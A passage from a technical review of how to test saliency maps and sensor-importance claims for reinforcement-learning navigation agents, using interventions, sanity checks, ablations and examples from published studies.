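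Integrated gradients from an image without an obstacle should give the old image its full contribution of 0.995. But nearly all of the rise in the output happens while the obstacle signal is still close to 0, so with 10 equally spaced points the method gives only about 0.003. The completeness check would reveal the error. Removing the obstacle from the old image and rerunning the policy gives the correct contribution directly.

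Ismail and colleagues found a similar failure in trained networks. They generated series of 100 time steps with 100 random features each. In one block of features and steps, they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, then trained an LSTM to tell the classes apart. With the block in the middle of the series, the LSTM classified 98.6 percent of the series correctly, so it must have retained information from the block until the end. Yet its saliency map had an overlap of 0.000 with the block, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

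The overlap was also 0.000 when the block came early in the series, but the LSTM was right only 53.4 percent of the time in that test, close to guessing. It had not learned to use the block, so the block's absence from the map was not an error. The overlap measure is strict, since even the best network in these three tests scored only 0.124. That network had direct access to all earlier inputs, which gives gradients a short path to each of them. Adding this access requires training a new network, so it can't explain an existing policy, although some newer agents store past images and already have such paths.

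The opposite problem, large gradients for images that should not matter, appears in Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*. They trained agents with seven kinds of memory on simple video games, and calculated each earlier image's share of the gradient:

$$\delta_s = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_s} Q_t(a) \rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{t}\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q_t(a) \rVert_1}$$

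Here $o_s$ is the image at step $s$, $Q_t(a)$ is the agent's estimate at step $t$ of the future reward after action $a$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values over all pixels. A second version uses action probabilities instead of reward estimates. Because the formula does not multiply gradients by inputs, it has the same weakness as the gradient column in the obstacle example. For the LEFT logit in that example, it would give the current image 34 percent and the image with the obstacle only 17 percent.

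Each game has a version in which the current image shows everything the agent needs, so older images should have no influence. But in every game and with every kind of memory, images from the first two thirds of an episode accounted for a substantial share of the gradient. Adding noise to a single past image changed the agents' later reward estimates and preferred actions, so the gradients reflected at least some real influence. Shuffling the first few images also had an effect, and since each image was still a normal one, the cause had to be the memory rather than the image encoder. A bright region in an old, irrelevant image may therefore correctly show that the policy depends on something it should ignore.

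### What recurrent states contain

Maps of earlier images show where a remembered influence came from. To find out what the recurrent state holds, researchers train a second model to predict facts about the surroundings from that state. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called iSEE. The agents moved through simulated rooms, and each had a GRU whose state was 512 numbers, or units. Some agents had to reach given coordinates, as in PointGoal, and others had to find an object such as a bowl.

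A person steered through the rooms, deliberately bumping into things and revisiting places. The researchers then made all the agents follow these routes and recorded the activations of their GRU units at each step, which gave about 28,000 samples for training the second model and 20,000 for testing it. The model, a set of decision trees, predicted, for example, whether the target was visible or whether the agent could reach a position at a certain distance and angle. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with agents whose GRU had random weights.

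For the better of the two object-finding agents, predictions of whether the position straight ahead was reachable correlated at 0.45 with the truth. They were less accurate for positions behind the agent, and much less accurate for untrained agents. For the PointGoal agents, reachability could be predicted in all directions, but it could also be predicted from untrained networks. When the camera image was replaced by zeros, positions behind the agent were easier to predict than those in front. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that a change in the goal distance shows that the agent has just moved, so the place behind it must be free. If so, some of the apparent knowledge about obstacles came from the GPS input.

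They then tested whether the agents used this information by fixing selected units at their average values:

| Agent | Units fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Object-finding | 10 that best predicted target visibility | Large fall in SPL |
| Object-finding | Those that best predicted reachability | Smaller fall in SPL, higher success rate |
| PointGoal | 50 that best predicted reachability | Almost none |
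| PointGoal | 6 that predicted the distance to the target | Drastic fall in performance |

The PointGoal agent clearly needed the units that carried the target distance, but the reachability result is ambiguous. Either the agent did not need the information, or the remaining 462 units held enough of it. Dwivedi and colleagues note that removing 10 percent of the units had no impact, which suggests redundancy. By contrast, Jin and Jia (2025) found in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* that disturbing the most informative parts of a maze agent's recurrent state sharply reduced its performance.

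The untrained networks matter because a recurrent layer can store information without learning to. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, trained agents but left the recurrent layer at its random starting weights. These agents could recall inputs over hundreds of steps, and on most tasks they performed about as well as fully trained ones. Whatever the weights of a linear recurrent layer, its state is a weighted sum of all earlier inputs, as in the obstacle example. So successful prediction from the recurrent state is weak evidence that training taught the policy to remember something, unless prediction from an untrained network is clearly worse.

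### Map-like memory in agents without vision

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for agents without a camera. The agents received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, yet they usually reached goals in unfamiliar simulated houses. To measure how far back the agents' memory mattered, the researchers rebuilt the LSTM's state from only the most recent observations. With a single observation the agents almost always failed, and performance kept improving up to about 1,000 observations, over which agents travelled 89 metres on average.

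The state also held information about collisions, although the agents had no touch sensor. A simple classifier could use the state to tell with 98 percent accuracy whether the last action had led to a collision. A sighted agent might also learn to detect collisions from its position signal. If it then turned after hitting a table leg it hadn't seen, the cause would not appear in any of its images.

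In another experiment, the researchers gave an agent's final memory to a second agent trained to use such memories, then sent the second agent from the same start to the same goal. It took shortcuts and reached an SPL of 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first agent. About 13 points is a better estimate of the memory's contribution than the full difference, because second agents that started with an empty memory or one from an untrained network scored roughly 72. The transplanted memory was equally useful for the return journey, which would be surprising if it held only a list of turns.

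A separate network then used the final memory to draw a floor plan of places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The overlap with the real plan, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, averaged 32.5 percent for trained agents and 12.5 percent for untrained ones. Training had therefore taught the agents to store the layout. But when Wijmans and colleagues repeated the analysis with agents that had a depth camera, they found no conclusive evidence of maps. They suspect that a camera allows simpler strategies. So the first result is a poor basis for assuming that an RGB-D agent like the one in the robot study stores a map.

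### Memory on a real robot

Janny and colleagues tested how much a physical robot relied on its memory by resetting the GRU's state to zero at different intervals. Their standard setup already reset the state when the robot came within 2 metres of the goal.

| When the memory was reset | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Within 2 metres of the goal (standard) | 100 |
| Every 30 seconds | 85 |
| Every 10 seconds | 80 |
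| Every 3 seconds | 75 |
| Never | 40 |

The robot still reached its goal in three quarters of episodes when its memory was limited to 3 seconds, so its current sensor readings and a short history provided most of what it needed. For the agents without vision, by contrast, the past 1,000 steps mattered. Judging by the round percentages, each condition probably had about 20 episodes. If so, the robot succeeded in only one fewer episode with 10 seconds of memory than with 30, and one fewer again with 3, and these differences are too small to show a trend.

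The fall to 40 percent without any reset is much larger. Near the goal, the accumulated memory made the robot perform worse, so a large gradient for an old image there could point to the cause of a mistake. This may happen because an unusual observation stays in the recurrent state and disturbs later actions, as the video-game experiments suggest, but the success rates alone cannot confirm it.

Janny and colleagues also used the robot's memory to predict its future positions and the layout of free and occupied space. The layout result differs from the inconclusive one for simulated agents with depth cameras, but the robots, sensors and training also differed. Predictable future positions are consistent with planning, but a robot's speed and goal direction already reveal much about where it will be a moment later.

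To compare the sensors, they calculated Shapley values. Odometry, the robot's estimate of its own movement, and the range scan, which measures distances to surrounding surfaces, had the most influence, while the colour image had little. This is consistent with the camera's importance in the 2021 study, where the RGB-D images were the policy's only direct source of information about obstacles. The later robot could detect obstacles with its range scan.

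Resets can also make the maps easier to interpret. Immediately after a reset, only the current image can influence the action, so a single-frame map leaves out no relevant images. With a reset every 3 seconds, the analyst never needs maps for images more than 3 seconds old, although the robot may behave differently than it would with its full memory.

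## Testing whether an input caused the action

A saliency map can suggest that a highlighted region caused an action, but testing this requires an intervention, which means changing the input or the scene and running the policy again. Researchers who use saliency maps have seldom done this.

### How often researchers test their maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning for claims that rested on saliency maps. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers, all about agents playing Atari games. In 40 cases the researchers used the map to explain the agent's behaviour, but they added experimental evidence in only 3. The 7 percent figure that Beylier and colleagues cite comes from this survey.

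One of the three tests took little effort. Researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet next to the usual path. The agent left the pellet uneaten, as they had predicted. By contrast, Atrey and colleagues argue that no experiment could refute another paper's claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. They object that the claim doesn't specify what the agent would do if it had understood the diver correctly.

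The researchers then tested three popular kinds of claim on agents without recurrent memory, using versions of two games in which they could move any object. The first claim came from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, is often bright on saliency maps, and observers had concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. But it became less bright when the researchers shifted the wall to the left, and brighter when they shifted it to the right. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The tunnel alone therefore could not explain the brightness, which also depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

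The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure in the saliency maps. The researchers changed the score in four ways, such as fixing it at one value or resetting it to zero at intervals, and ran 50 games for each. All four changes altered the rewards the agent collected, usually because it died early, yet the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Three of the four correlations are statistically significant, but even the largest accounts for under 8 percent of the variation.

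The maps were partly right here, because the agent did respond to the score. But they didn't show how the agent used the score or how badly a false score would affect it.

### When a correlation disappears

The third claim is the most relevant to a robot approaching a box. In Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed brighter in the saliency maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to attend to nearby enemies. The researchers recorded distance and brightness over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer or farther away. The correlations below are for perturbation saliency, a method that blurs a region and measures how much the output changes. A negative value means that closer enemies were brighter.

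| Enemy | Correlation during normal play | Correlation when researchers moved the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

All five correlations were statistically significant during normal play, but only the one for enemy 1 remained significant after the intervention. Most of the pattern was probably caused by something other than distance, such as where on the board enemies tend to come close. The result is less certain for enemies 2 to 5 because the researchers had fewer measurements for them.

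In the robot study by Sadek and colleagues, the importance of visual input rose as the boxes came closer, but the control episode changed too many things at once to show that distance was the cause.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring hypotheses, not for explaining behaviour. They tested perturbation saliency; object saliency, which covers whole objects; and Jacobian saliency, which takes the gradient of the action logits with respect to the pixels. They did not test Grad-CAM, but it also relies on gradients of a logit, so their doubts plausibly extend to it. Its maps could still do better or worse in the same experiments.

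Later researchers have mostly accepted the criticism and looked for more rigorous ways to use the maps. Beylier and colleagues still describe saliency maps as primarily exploratory in reinforcement learning, and they take measurements throughout training to make the analysis more systematic. Grad-CAM has remained in use, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions several studies that apply it to agents. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), an early example, used Grad-CAM to draw a map for each action of a simulated robot arm. The researchers found the maps hard to interpret and preferred a method that covers parts of the image, though they based this on their own impression of the pictures.

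### Writing a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in a fixed form: a set of objects is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For the robot, this could read: "The boxes are salient, so the policy has learned to detect a blocked path to the goal, which makes the robot turn away." This version leads to predictions that can turn out to be false:

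- If the boxes stay in place and the goal moves so that they no longer block the way, the probability of turning should fall.
- If a sofa of the same size replaces the boxes, the probability should stay about the same.
- If the boxes move to the left or right along with the goal, the saliency should move with them.

The choice of intervention also matters, and Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A distortion, such as blurring part of an image, changes pixels but nothing in the scene. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the scene but keeps the property of interest, as when they shifted the wall and its tunnel together. A "fat-hand" intervention accidentally changes something else that matters. Moving a goal from behind the boxes to the far end of a corridor would be an example, because it changes the distance to the goal as well as whether the boxes are in the way.

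Mirroring the inputs is an easy way to test a navigation policy while preserving the meaning of the scene. The analyst flips the colour and depth images from left to right, reverses the sign of the goal direction, and swaps LEFT and RIGHT in the previous action. The result is a plausible view of a mirrored room. If the policy responds to the layout, the probabilities of LEFT and RIGHT should roughly swap, and the map should flip too. Training doesn't force a policy to be symmetric, so small differences are normal. But if the map highlights an obstacle on the left and stays bright on the left after the flip, it depends on position in the image rather than on the obstacle.

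Memory complicates all these tests. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, because they can memorise what they have seen. If an analyst removes a box at step 20 and puts it back at step 21, its absence still affects the policy at step 21. Restoring the saved recurrent state before each test prevents this. For interventions that last several steps, each version needs its own run from the same saved starting point. The mirror test works best at the first step of an episode, when the memory is empty, because there is no simple way to mirror a recurrent state.

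### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

Before running interventions, an analyst can check whether the map depends on the network's training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and drawing the map again. If the new map looks the same, it can't contain information about what the network learned. They randomised image classifiers layer by layer, starting with the layer closest to the output. They also compared maps from normally trained classifiers with maps from classifiers trained on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

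Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Grad-CAM's maps stayed almost the same regardless of the network's weights. A simple edge detector, which involves no trained network, also produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps. A map that traces a box could therefore show little more than the box's edges.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local patterns of two images. By this measure, its maps before and after randomisation were about as similar as those of the methods that failed. This may be because its maps show smooth, coarse blobs, which can have a similar structure even when their causes differ.

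Later work showed that the test is harder to interpret than it first seemed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map of pure noise scores very well on SSIM, because noise from one network is uncorrelated with noise from another. They also argued that a correct map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers change. The lower layers still respond to the same parts of the image, and a region they ignore can't influence the output, whatever weights the upper layers have.

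Grad-CAM's formula makes this easy to see. Take again the two feature maps with values of 4 at the upper left and 2 at the lower right. With both weights at 0.5, the map was

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that randomising the layers above the encoder changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.9. The feature maps are the same as before, so the new map is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0\\0&1.8\end{pmatrix}$$

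The two empty cells are still empty, and the rank correlation between the maps is 0.78, even though the new weights are meaningless. The important change is that the other bright cell is now the brighter of the two.

Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, add to the problem. Many navigation policies use ResNet encoders, which have these connections. Binder and colleagues found that after they randomised a single layer of a 34-layer ResNet, its output scores were still clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map of such a network should also change only partly. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) makes the more general objection that nothing guarantees randomisation will disrupt a model enough to change a correct explanation.

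The result also depends on the task and on how the analyst compares the maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed when the networks had to pick out one of several objects in an image. Binder and colleagues point to an earlier finding that integrated gradients passes only if the comparison keeps the signs of the values. They object to using the test as the only criterion or to rank methods, but they do not reject the idea that a good map should depend on the weights. The test is still a standard check, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes it in its catalogue of evaluation methods.

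*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compared maps from trained and randomised networks in 1,000 game states for each of four Atari agents. It also compared each map with an inverted copy, so that a reversal of signs would not count as a real change.

A navigation study needs a similarly large sample because its maps have few cells. The rank correlation between two unrelated maps of $n$ cells has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. For a 3 by 2 map, that is 0.45, so a single pair of unrelated maps can easily have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5. Averaging over 200 independent observations reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03. The observations should come from many episodes, since neighbouring steps of one episode look almost alike. The comparison should use the original signed cell values, before any enlargement.

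### Comparing the map with a trivial rule

A map can depend on the network's weights and match an appealing explanation better than chance without supporting that explanation. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, for example, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots in mazes and gave a policy the distances from the goal to 256 landmarks. The policy used attention, which assigns each landmark a weight that sets how much it contributes to the next calculation.

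In principle, this network could plan a route. The length of the shortest path through a landmark is

$$\min_i\,\big[\,d(a_i, s) + d(a_i, g)\,\big]$$

where $d$ is the walking distance, $a_i$ is landmark $i$, $s$ is the agent's position and $g$ is the goal. If the policy planned in this way, its attention should concentrate on the landmark with the smallest sum. The researchers checked 4,096 pairs of position and goal in two separately trained policies. The best landmark received 1.59 times as much attention as expected by chance in one policy and 1.43 times as much in the other, which looks like evidence of planning.

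They then tried a rule that ignores where the agent is and always picks the landmark nearest the goal. That landmark received 2.52 and 1.85 times the chance level of attention. Attention matched this trivial rule better than the planning rule, and the apparent evidence of planning probably arose because the best landmark is often close to the goal.

Path lengths support the same conclusion. A route through the landmark with the most attention was 9.0 maze cells long for one policy and 11.8 for the other. A route through the best landmark was 5.4 cells long, and one through a random landmark was 11.3. The researchers conclude that the policy attends to the region around the goal and does not compute shortest paths.

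The same check works for attention over landmarks and for saliency maps of images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that boxes cover 30 percent of the camera image and receive 45 percent of a Grad-CAM map's brightness, which is 1.5 times what an even spread would give them. A robot driving towards boxes usually has them in the middle of its view, so a fixed central blob, drawn without looking at the image, might put 60 percent of its brightness on them, or 2.0 times the even share. In that case, the Grad-CAM result is no evidence that the policy recognises boxes.

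For a claim about obstacles, the trivial rule can instead highlight the nearest surfaces in the depth image, and for a claim about objects it can highlight edges. A saliency map that fails to beat such a rule adds nothing to what the rule already explains, though beating it does not prove the claim.

### A two-by-two test of depth and goal

A direct test of two sensors changes each of them separately and both together. It needs only one moment of an episode and four runs of the policy:

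1. Save every input and the recurrent state at the chosen step. Rerun the policy to check that it gives the original action probabilities.
2. Prepare two depth images from the same position, one with a clear path ahead and one with an obstacle across it.
3. Prepare two goal vectors with the same distance, one pointing to the left and one equally far to the right.
4. Run the policy on all four combinations, restoring the saved recurrent state each time.
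5. Record the probability of each action.

The table shows invented values for the probability of turning left.

| | Goal to the left | Goal to the right | Effect of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path clear | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Path blocked | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Effect of depth | 0.20 | 0.40 | |

Moving the goal from right to left raises the probability by 0.65 if the path is clear but only by 0.45 if it is blocked. Blocking the path adds 0.20 if the goal is on the left and 0.40 if it is on the right. Each sensor's effect depends on the other sensor's reading, so no single percentage can describe how much the agent relies on the goal.

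Such a percentage depends on which input the analyst changes first. The probability rises by 0.85 when the path changes from clear to blocked and the goal moves from right to left. If the analyst changes the goal first, the goal accounts for 0.65 of this rise, or 76 percent. If the analyst changes the depth image first, the goal accounts for 0.45, or 53 percent. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives 65 percent, but this average doesn't show that the agent relies on depth twice as much when the goal is on the right.

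Part of the difference could come from the probability scale, since a probability of 0.70 can rise by only 0.30. The logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, has no upper limit. On that scale, the goal's effect is 3.8 with a clear path and 2.4 with a blocked one, and depth's effect is 1.3 with the goal on the left and 2.7 with it on the right. Each input's effect still depends on the other input, so the limit on probabilities doesn't explain the whole pattern.

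If the policy also receives a colour image, the analyst can either leave it unchanged or change it to match the depth image. Leaving it unchanged isolates the effect of depth, but in the blocked case the colour image then shows free floor where the depth image shows an obstacle. Changing both images keeps them consistent and measures the effect of the camera as a whole. The analyst can compare the two approaches by treating colour as a third factor, which raises the number of combinations from four to eight.

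The saved recurrent state can also conflict with the new inputs. If the goal has been on the left for twenty steps, the recurrent state reflects that, and a sudden switch to the right never occurred in training. Repeating the test at the first step of an episode, when the recurrent state is empty, shows whether the results depend on this conflict.

A single moment is weak evidence of how an agent generally behaves, so the test should cover many steps in several buildings. The analyst can then check Grad-CAM by plotting the obstacle's effect at each step next to the importance curve. If the curve peaks where the obstacle has little effect, the curve is not a reliable guide to when the camera matters.

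### Four ways to take a sensor away

In the two-by-two test, the analyst replaces one realistic reading with another. Researchers also blank a sensor, move objects in the scene, or train a new agent without the sensor. These methods test different things, so their results can be very different.

| Method | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blanking the sensor | How this policy copes with that kind of failure | The blank reading may be unfamiliar or have a meaning of its own |
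| Swapping in a real reading from another moment | Whether this policy's action depends on the content of the reading | The sensors may contradict each other |
| Moving objects in the simulator | Whether the agent would act differently in a different scene | Several sensors change at once |
| Retraining without the sensor | Whether an agent can do the task without it | The new agent may use a different strategy |

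Blanking takes the least work, but an image of zeros is rarely neutral. In many Atari games black is close to the background colour, so painting an object black roughly deletes it. A depth image has no neutral value, because every number stands for a distance. Atrey and colleagues also warn that the network's output may not be well defined for an image the game could never produce.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues show how much the result can depend on the kind of damage. They damaged only the colour image given to trained PointGoal agents and left the depth image clean. The table gives SPL out of 100 for each kind of damage with adjustable levels, at its most severe level.

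| Change to the colour image | Agent with colour only | Agent with colour and depth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| Low light | 75.2 | 85.0 |
| Defocus blur | 53.6 | 85.5 |
| Speckle noise | 48.6 | 84.7 |
| Narrower field of view | 31.7 | 73.6 |
| Spatter, imitating dirt or water on the lens | 24.7 | 84.8 |

The colour-only agent could seem to rely moderately or almost completely on a clear picture, depending on the test. The other agent's SPL fell by 11 points with the narrower field of view, a drop that a researcher who tried only blur and noise would have missed. Yet judging by the spatter result, this agent seems not to need colour at all, and the researchers suggest that it relies much less on the colour image.

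The type of damage that most reduces an image classifier's accuracy is not necessarily the worst for navigation. Speckle noise reduced a classifier's accuracy on photographs from 70 to 8 percent and spatter reduced it to 20 percent, yet spatter hurt the colour-only navigation agent far more than the noise did.

Further training helps show whether an agent fails because its input lacks information or because the input looks unfamiliar. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues continued training the colour-only agent with spattered images, its SPL rose from 24.7 to 77.4 after about 166,000 steps, compared with 75 million steps in the original training. The spattered images must therefore have contained most of the information the agent needed, and it initially failed largely because they looked unfamiliar. With the narrower field of view, SPL rose only to 61.8, which suggests that some useful information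 was missing. The agent did this extra training in the test environments, so knowledge of their layouts may explain part of both gains.

Swapping in a reading from another moment avoids unfamiliar images, because the sensor produced each reading. The swapped reading may still not match the other inputs, for example when the depth image shows a corridor and the colour image shows a kitchen wall. As a control, the analyst first swaps in a depth image with the same content, such as another view of an equally clear path. If the action probabilities still change a lot, the policy is reacting to the mismatch, which also explains part of the effect of swapping in a blocked path.

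Moving a box, either in the simulator or by hand with a real robot, keeps all the sensor readings consistent with each other. Doing this is the best test of a claim such as "the box made the robot turn", but it cannot show whether the robot detected the box through colour or depth. Removing a box from a stack against a wall may also change which route around the stack is shorter, which would make it a fat-hand intervention, meaning one that changes more than the intended variable.

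### Agents trained without a camera or a position signal

In the best-known example of retraining without a sensor, the DD-PPO experiments, Wijmans and colleagues trained a "blind" agent that received its position and the goal but no image. It did well on short routes, which mainly require turning towards the goal and walking straight, but on routes of 20 to 25 metres it reached an SPL of about 0.3, compared with 0.95 for the agent with a depth image.

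Most validation routes were between 2 and 12 metres long, so the averages hide this difference. The blind agent succeeded in 97.3 percent of all validation episodes and the depth agent in 99.7 percent. Average SPL is a better measure of the camera's value than success rate. It was 0.73 for the blind agent and 0.97 for the depth agent, because the blind agent usually arrived but took longer paths. The camera's value is clearest on the long routes, and a study that places all its goals a few metres away would miss it.

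Wijmans and colleagues also trained colour agents without the position sensor. After 2.5 billion steps, these reached an SPL of only 0.15, compared with 0.93 with the sensor. Removing the position sensor therefore lowered SPL by 0.78, while removing the colour camera lowered it by 0.20, from 0.93 to the blind agent's 0.73. The two losses add up to 0.98, more than the complete agent's score. As in the two-by-two test, the value of one sensor depends on having the other, so these losses can't be treated as shares of a total.

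The blind agent shows what an agent can achieve without a camera, but it doesn't show how the depth agent would act if its camera failed. The blind agent had billions of steps to develop its own strategies, such as using collisions to detect walls. The depth agent never had to learn these, and could fail even on short routes if someone covered its lens. Wijmans and colleagues call the blind agent an "admittedly imperfect" test of their hypothesis that agents exploit regularities in building layouts.

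Retraining can also understate how much an existing policy uses a sensor. If two sensors carry the same information, an agent retrained without one can use the other, although the original agent may depend heavily on the one removed. A Grad-CAM map describes a particular trained policy, so a test of the map has to intervene on that same policy.

### A recent claim about maps and collisions

Navigation researchers still draw causal conclusions from saliency maps without intervening on the inputs. *Narrate2Nav* (Payandeh, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy that steers a robot among people using recent colour images and a goal position. A larger network that also received written descriptions of the scene guided the policy's training, but the robot needs no text when it runs.

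Payandeh and colleagues compared Narrate2Nav with three other policies, GNM, ViNT and NoMaD, in one outdoor and one indoor scene where the robot should have stopped for people. Narrate2Nav's map highlighted the people in the robot's path. The other policies' maps often highlighted the whole scene or irrelevant parts, and those policies predicted paths that ran into people. The researchers attribute the inaccurate paths to the poor maps.

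The study did not test whether the predicted path would change if the people were removed from the images or a highlighted region was altered. The policies also differ in design and training, so any of these differences could have produced both the unfocused maps and the bad paths. The maps show activations in the last layer of each image encoder. In Narrate2Nav, the goal enters the network after this encoder, so the map would look the same even if the goal were moved to a place where the people were no longer in the way.

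In their only experiment that removes a component, they trained without the text encoder, which processes the written descriptions. The average distance between the predicted and actual paths rose from 0.16 to 0.19. This supports their claim that the text improves the paths, but it doesn't involve the maps. They could also have drawn maps for this reduced version, which would have been a fairer comparison because the rest of the design was the same.

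The trials on a real robot only weakly support the link. The researchers counted a collision whenever a person had to give way to the robot. Narrate2Nav had 13 collisions in 40 trials, compared with 20 for NoMaD and 21 for ViNT. A gap this size could be due to chance. At intersections, Narrate2Nav had 3 collisions in 10 trials, the same as GNM and ViNT. When following a person, it had 2 in 10, compared with 1 for NoMaD.

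The researchers already had recorded images, so with little extra work they could edit the people out of a scene and run each policy again. If Narrate2Nav then predicted a path straight ahead instead of stopping, the people caused the stop. If the other policies predicted the same path with and without the people, the people had no effect on those predictions. To test the maps, the researchers could cover the map's brightest region in one copy of each image and an equally large dark region in another. If the map is a good guide to what the policy uses, covering the bright region should change the path more.

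## Applying the method to agents that follow language instructions

Many navigation agents of 2025 and 2026 build on vision-language models, networks trained on large collections of images and text. A person tells the agent where to go in words, such as "leave the office, turn right and stop near the blue trash can". The agents discussed here have no goal vector, and their language models receive colour images without depth. The comparison is therefore between the current image, the stored past images and the instruction, rather than between camera and GPS.

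*NaVILA* (Cheng, Kautz and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent of this kind for legged robots. The agent receives the instruction, the current image and a sample of earlier images that always includes the first, and it writes its next move as text, such as "turn right 30 degrees". *Uni-NaVid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents another, which chooses its next four actions at once, each from the usual FORWARD, LEFT, RIGHT and STOP.

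| | Agent in the 2021 robot study | Uni-NaVid |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Colour and depth | Colour |
| Goal | Distance and direction, updated at every step | Written instruction, the same throughout |
| Memory | Recurrent state | Compressed past images |
| Image features | Convolutional feature maps | One list of numbers per image patch |
| Output | One action | Four actions |

Saliency maps of NaVILA's language model explain only part of the robot's behaviour. A second network carries out that model's written commands and uses a lidar to avoid obstacles. If the robot steps around a box, it may be responding to the lidar readings, which a map of the camera image would not show.

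### From image patches to a map

The image encoder in these agents is typically a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others, and attention weights set how much it takes from each. The language model then processes the image tokens together with the instruction's tokens, which are words or parts of words.

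Grad-CAM needs feature maps, and a transformer has no single equivalent. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common substitutes. The one closest to the original method arranges the tokens of one layer in the same grid as the image patches. The first number of every token forms the first feature map, the second number forms the second, and so on. Grad-CAM then works as usual, averaging the gradients in each map, multiplying the map by that average, adding up the results and removing negative values.

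The resulting map is harder to interpret than one from a convolutional network. Each layer mixes information between patches, so a deep token may carry information from anywhere in the image, and a bright patch is weaker evidence that that part of the image influenced the action. Token values can also be negative, so a patch can be bright because a negative value is multiplied by a negative weight.

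The choice of layer also matters more, because the usual advice for convolutional networks, to use the last layer, fails here. A vision transformer that classifies images usually computes its answer from one extra token, the class token, and does not use the patch tokens after the last layer. The patch tokens' gradients there are zero, and Wall and colleagues found that maps from the final layer can be nearly blank. A policy built on a language model has the same problem, because it predicts the next word from the last token in the sequence. At the output of the final layer, the gradient is zero for every image token, even if the image determined the action through earlier layers.

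One way around this is to use the gradient at the class token, or at the last token of a language model, as the weights for all patches. This can change which patch is brightest. Take four patches with tokens of two numbers each: (4, 0) at the upper left, (0, 2) at the lower right and (0, 0) for the other two. If the average gradients over the patches are 0.5 and 0.5, the upper-left patch gets the value 2 and the lower-right patch gets 1. If the gradients at the last token are 0.1 and 1, the values are 0.4 and 2, so the lower-right patch becomes the brightest.

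*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this as its Grad-CAM baseline. In that version, the weights are the language model's output weights for the word being explained. The map shows how strongly each patch's own token points to that word, which differs from how much the patch influenced the choice of the word. This is a serious problem for navigation because these language models process a prompt from left to right, so if the images come before the instruction, the image tokens cannot depend on it. The map for "left" would be identical whether the instruction was to turn left or right at the sofa.

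Other adaptations use the attention weights instead of the tokens and multiply them by their gradients. A standard vision transformer with 12 layers has 144 possible maps, because each layer has six places to take features from and there are two ways to weight them. Plain attention adds 12 more. Wall and colleagues drew these maps for a photograph of a dog, and some highlighted the dog while others highlighted its surroundings.

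One study examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Only 26 justified the adaptation or cited earlier work that did, and 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. The sample covers one journal and several large conferences, so the shares could differ elsewhere. But researchers who use Grad-CAM on a transformer policy still need to report the layer, features, weighting and target score, because the method's name alone doesn't specify how the map was computed.

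### Past images and actions written as words

Storing past images helps the analyst because the gradient can go directly from an action to each stored image, without passing through a long chain of recurrent states where it might fade. The drawback is that agents compress the images they store. Uni-NaVid's encoder produces 256 tokens per image, but the language model receives 64 for the current image, 4 for each of the previous 64 images and 1 for each older one. The agent also merges neighbouring old images if they are very similar.

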